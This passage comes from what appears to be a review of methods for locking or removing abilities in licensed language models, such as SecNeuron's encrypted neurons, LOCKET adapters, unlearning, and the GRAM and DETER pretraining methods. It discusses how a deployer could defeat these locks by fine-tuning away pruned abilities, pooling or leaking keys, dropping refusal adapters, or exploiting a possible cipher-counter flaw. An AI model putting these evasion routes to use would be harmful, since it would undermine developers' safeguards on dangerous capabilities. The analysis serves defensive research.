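3. It divides the neurons into sets that don't overlap. Two tasks give four sets: health only, programming only, both and neither. Five tasks can give as many as 32.
4. It encrypts each set with a separate key, using AES, a standard cipher.
5. It locks each key under a policy, using a method called attribute-based encryption. The policy for health might require *Institution = Hospital* and *Licence = True*. A licence for either task opens the neurons that both tasks share, and any licence at all opens the neurons that belong to neither.
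6. It gives the hospital a secret key that matches the hospital's attributes. The hospital's software decrypts the sets this key opens and prunes the rest, meaning that it deletes those neurons. If they stayed in the model, their scrambled weights would spoil its other work.

The penalty in the first step protects the permitted tasks. Suppose one neuron's average activation is 0.9 on programming and 0.2 on health, while another's is 0.8 and 0.7. Both are very active on programming, but with λ at 1 they score 0.7 and 0.1. The developer can lock the first without doing much harm to diagnosis, but locking the second would probably do much more harm.

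A hospital with only a health licence gets three of the four sets, and the programming-only neurons stay locked. If it later buys a programming licence, the developer generates a new secret key in 0.006 seconds and sends 694 bytes. Without SecNeuron, the developer would have to encrypt the whole model again and send 6.4 gigabytes. These figures are for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. The hospital's computer then needs between 45 and 167 seconds to decrypt the neurons, depending on whether the developer has supplied a list of which key fits which neuron.

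### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested two sizes each of OPT, Galactica and Google's Gemma-2, ranging from 6.7 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks included health, email, code, stories and "maths", for which they used a physics dataset. They measured next-token accuracy, the share of tokens in a test text that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

The table shows two of the licences tested. The one for OPT-6.7b is similar to the hospital's, since it permits health and maths but not code.

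| Task | OPT-6.7b, full | OPT-6.7b, health and maths licensed | Gemma-2-27b, full | Gemma-2-27b, email, maths and stories licensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 47.21% | 45.58% | 53.99% | 27.76% (locked) |
| Email | 60.74% | 28.01% (locked) | 63.03% | 59.95% |
| Code | 71.71% | 24.76% (locked) | 81.99% | 50.75% (locked) |
| Maths | 65.76% | 62.23% | 86.35% | 84.95% |
| Stories | 55.89% | 23.50% (locked) | 60.08% | 59.41% |

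The method works roughly as intended on OPT-6.7b, reducing accuracy on code by almost two thirds and accuracy on health by less than two percentage points.

However, the abstract overstates the results. Wang and colleagues write there that SecNeuron keeps accuracy on unauthorised tasks below 25% and lowers accuracy on authorised tasks by no more than 2%. Across all the partial licences they report for these two models, only four of the 15 results for unauthorised tasks are below 25%, and the highest is 50.75%, for code on Gemma-2-27b. Authorised tasks sometimes lose more than two points, and the largest loss is about four.

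The way SecNeuron treats shared neurons may partly explain the high figure for code. A licence for email unlocks every neuron that email shares with code. When Wang and colleagues locked email as well as health and code, Gemma's accuracy on code fell further, to 36.73%. Permitting maths may have a similar effect to permitting email, because maths and code seem to draw on some of the same abilities. Broader licences are therefore likely to weaken the locks, since they leave customers with more of the neurons that help with forbidden tasks.

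It is hard to say what 50.75% means in practice. Code contains many predictable tokens, such as brackets and repeated variable names, so a model can predict half of them and still be unable to write a working program. Wang and colleagues make this point themselves, with an example in which the restricted Gemma model is asked for ransomware and produces nothing meaningful, even though its accuracy on code is still above 35%. But one example isn't much evidence, and they didn't run the models' programs to see how many worked, which a hospital would want to know.

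Locking the code task also cut accuracy on a dataset of malicious code from 59% to 15%, a larger relative drop than either model in the table showed on ordinary code. Accuracy again seems to measure token prediction, so the 15% doesn't mean that 15% of attempts to write malicious code would succeed.

The method can separate only a limited number of tasks, and only if they are quite different. Each task needs some neurons of its own, whose removal makes the model bad at that task. Wang and colleagues put these at about 15% of the neurons, which would leave room for six tasks if none of them shared these neurons. Wang and colleagues also advise treating Python and Java as one task, because they are so similar. The hospital couldn't buy a licence for simple statistics scripts without getting the rest of programming too.

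### What the encryption proves

Wang and colleagues prove that if the two ciphers SecNeuron uses are secure, an attacker without the right key can't learn anything useful about the locked neurons from the encrypted file. A deployer with no licence gets a model with 0% accuracy on every task.

They also state that a deployer with a partial licence would have to search 2^128 possible keys to recover a locked task. This doesn't follow from the proof. The search would recover the original neurons, but the hospital only needs a model that can write programs, and it may be able to get one by training the model it already has. Locking a single task removes only about 12% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, so the hospital would start with 88% of them still working.

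The proof therefore covers the secrecy of the locked neurons, not whether the model can still do the task. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy straight after pruning and do not report trying to retrain the lost ability. This is the most important gap in the evaluation, because the deployer can retrain the decrypted part of the model.

The proof also assumes that the software uses the ciphers correctly, and the published algorithm leaves some doubt about this. SecNeuron uses a form of AES that combines the data with a stream of numbers generated from the key and a counter, which is safe only if no part of the stream is reused. The algorithm starts each neuron's counter at that neuron's number. One neuron's weights use hundreds of counter values, so neighbouring neurons with the same key would share most of their stream unless the software also varies something else. This would be easy to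 fix, but someone should check it before a developer relies on the method.

Customers can also share what they have unlocked. Attribute-based encryption stops two customers from combining their attributes to unlock a task that neither can unlock alone. For example, a hospital without a licence and a licensed company that isn't a hospital can't open the health neurons together. But a hospital with a health licence and a software firm with a programming licence can pool their keys and run both tasks. Customers whose licences together cover every task can rebuild the whole model. Wang and colleagues accept this and treat it as outside the scope of their work.

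A leaked key does more damage here than it would if each customer had a separate key. The developer encrypts the model only once, so the same key unlocks the programming neurons in every copy. If one software firm leaks that key, every hospital with the encrypted file can use it to unlock those neurons.

The developer also cannot take an ability back. The 694-byte update works well for adding a task, but a hospital whose programming licence expires can keep the neurons it has already decrypted. The child mode that Wang and colleagues describe has the same weakness if the child can reach the stored keys. Keeping the keys and the decrypted model in a TEE would help, but the restriction would again depend on hardware that the customer possesses.

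### Who receives the full weights

SecNeuron at least prevents the deployer from reading some of the weights. Several other proposals restrict the model's abilities only while it is running. These do not solve the problem of local deployment if the deployer receives all the weights in usable form, because the deployer then decides whether to apply the restriction.

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply the security principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access a job requires. They replace a matrix of weights *W* with the product of two matrices, *B* and *A*, and let an operator choose how much of the product to use:

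*W*(*g*) = *b₁a₁* + *b₂a₂* + … + *b_g a_g*

Here *b_i* is the *i*-th column of *B* and *a_i* is the *i*-th row of *A*. With a small *g*, the model can perform fewer kinds of computation. At the highest *g*, it works as it did originally. Further training keeps the model usable at the values in between.

When Rauba and colleagues lowered *g* in a model with a billion parameters, it became worse at checking whether brackets were balanced, starting with the hardest examples. Lowering one setting for the whole model therefore weakens it generally, and wouldn't separate diagnosis from programming. They got closer to task restriction with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. By reducing only certain layers, they lowered its scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving those in other subjects.

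A cloud operator could use this to give each customer a different setting. But a hospital that runs the model itself has all of *A* and *B* and can choose the highest *g*. Rauba and colleagues don't claim to prevent this, since they designed the setting for the deployer to control. They also warn that fine-tuning may bring back suppressed abilities. A developer could instead delete the unused columns and rows before delivery, which would leave the hospital with a smaller model and no setting to raise. They didn't test whether such a model could relearn the abilities it had lost.

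An earlier paper, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), suggests training separate small expert modules within the model on sensitive subjects such as advanced virology. A gate switches each module on when a question needs it. If a user asks which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, the model starts to answer and the virology gate opens. Software outside the model detects this and checks whether the user has suitable credentials, such as a post at a recognised research institute. If the user doesn't, the software stops the answer.

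The gate works as a classifier here, much like a probe, and the software that reads it is an ordinary enforcement point. Wybitul's main reason for the design is that the classifier is part of the model and so would be as capable as the model. That could make it harder to fool than a small external filter, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. If the hospital ran the model on its own server, it would also run the software that checks credentials and could let every answer through.

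Huang and Singh (2026) describe a similar system in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. Their base models already contain many experts and use a few of them for each token. They add a private group of experts, trained on using software tools, and a rule that determines whether a request may use the private group or only the public one. The rule depends on trusted information about the user, so nothing in the prompt can change the outcome. They tested the rule on 96 cases where it should have blocked access, and the private experts never ran.

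This is strong evidence that the switch works, but the benefit of the private experts it locks away varied between tests. On one outside test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used tools correctly in 72% of cases with them and 51% without. On another, they made almost no difference. Huang and Singh also point out that the public part of the model may already have the ability in question. Their guarantee assumes that the adversary can't change the weights, the software or the host computer, but a local deployer can change all three.

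Some designs add the restriction to a finished model. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) is designed for chatbot operators who sell features such as maths or coding separately. For each feature a customer hasn't bought, the operator attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse such requests. In tests, the model refused all requests for locked features, and fewer than 5% of prompt attacks succeeded. He and colleagues assume that customers can only send prompts, and they acknowledge that earlier studies reactivated locked features by fine-tuning models whose weights were available. A local deployer of LOCKET wouldn't need to fine-tune, because it could run the base model without the adapters.

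All four designs could be useful to a cloud operator, and perhaps to a hospital that wants to restrict its own staff. To restrict the hospital itself, the developer has to withhold something. Huang and Singh's method would allow this, since the private experts are a separate block of about 151 million parameters that the developer could leave out. Whether leaving them out works depends on how easily the hospital can train a replacement.

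### Retraining a removed ability

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is known as unlearning, but the knowledge usually comes back quickly. Qi and colleagues found that two safeguards meant to survive retraining were less durable than reported. The more recent *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares three unlearning methods on a seven-billion-parameter model and finds that none withstands 200 steps of fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a developer could repeat the removal with little compute after each round of fine-tuning, but only while it still controls the weights.

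*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of related examples fully restored the knowledge its unlearning methods had removed, but fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not. If the same is true of task restrictions, a hospital that fine-tunes its model on patients' notes probably won't restore the model's ability to program by accident, but one that sets out to restore it may need only a few example programs.

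A model's behaviour on delivery is a poor guide to how easily someone can retrain it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows why, using a small classifier that sorts news stories into four subjects. The experiment sets one of the classifier's matrices to zero, so its output carries no information about the subject. It prepares 14 versions that differ only in the scale of an earlier matrix, so all of them give exactly the same output before retraining.

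Suppose the earlier matrix has scale *s* and the attacker retrains only the matrix that is now zero. The training signal that reaches this matrix is proportional to *s*, and so is the effect of any change to it on the output. Early progress is therefore proportional to *s*². With *s* at 0.1, the model learns about 100 times more slowly at first than with *s* at 1, and with *s* at 0 it doesn't learn at all. An attacker can avoid this obstacle by changing other weights, so a very small *s* isn't a real defence. Still, two models that are equally useless at a task can differ greatly in how hard it is to restore, and this difference can't be measured by next-token accuracy straight after pruning.

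In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to SecNeuron. They scored neurons in models specialised for maths or code by comparing their activations on that task with those on ordinary questions and conversation. When they removed the 10% of neurons most specific to the task, accuracy on it fell to zero, while the models' ordinary conversation changed much less. This supports Wang and colleagues' basic idea that a fairly small group of neurons can be essential to a task.

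Siam and colleagues then retrained some of their pruned models, but only those that had lost the neurons *least* relevant to the task. Removing 35% of these neurons from a seven-billion-parameter code model cut the share of programming problems it solved from 85% to 43%. Brief fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples raised it to 68%. A model that has lost its essential neurons might recover much less, or it might recover quite well because nearly all of the network would remain. Finding out would require retraining a model restricted with SecNeuron.

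### Keeping the ability out from the start

A developer can also try to prevent the released part of the model from learning the forbidden task. The simplest way is to filter the training data, but a developer offering five kinds of licence would have to train five models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method, GRAM, that gets a similar result from one training run. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later remove most of the specialist virology knowledge by removing that module. Wybitul had proposed training expert modules in much the same way, but GRAM has no learned gate, so the operator decides which modules are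 present.

To test GRAM, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then fine-tuned each restricted model on about half a million tokens from a subject it was supposed to lack. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did, whereas an unlearning method tested alongside it was mostly reversed. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models with up to five billion parameters.

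The Lisp test is the most relevant to the hospital. It suggests that a developer can separate one programming language from the others, a finer separation than Wang and colleagues thought practical. But the shared part of the model still learned other languages, so the test doesn't show that a model can be good at medicine and unable to program at all. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a forbidden ability overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

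GRAM also works better than data filtering when labels are incomplete. When only half the training text had labels, GRAM models performed on the removed subjects as though they had received 60% of the normal training, compared with 85% for data filtering. This is useful because no developer can label everything on the web. The result also shows that restricted models keep substantial ability in the removed subjects, since much of what they learn from general text applies there too.

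Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go a step further and train the model to be bad at the subject. They first remove the most medical documents from the training text, up to a fifth of the whole. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical research papers an adversary needs for fine-tuning before the model predicts such papers as well as an unrestricted model does. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

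| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million |

Recovering the suppressed capability took about 20 times the resources after suppression during training as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Suppression also reduced performance in biology, the nearest permitted subject, though far less than in medicine.

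Recovery still takes little data in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly the length of 15 or 20 books and about 0.01 per cent of the model's training text. But the test may make recovery look easier than it is. The unrestricted model had learned from educational web pages, so an adversary who fine-tunes on research papers also gains from adapting to their style. Even when Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning well beyond this point, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the model that had undergone only document filtering.

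Tests of these methods used models far smaller than a hospital would want, and mostly covered subjects where the aim is to keep out specialist knowledge. Programming is probably harder to keep out for long, because anyone can find huge amounts of code to retrain a model on. For a commercial licence, it may be enough that retraining would cost the hospital more than a programming licence.

Leaving the ability out is also less convenient in some ways than using SecNeuron. If the hospital later buys a programming licence, a developer using GRAM has to send the missing module. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with SecNeuron's 694 bytes. The module is still quick to download, but the developer can't take it back when the licence ends.
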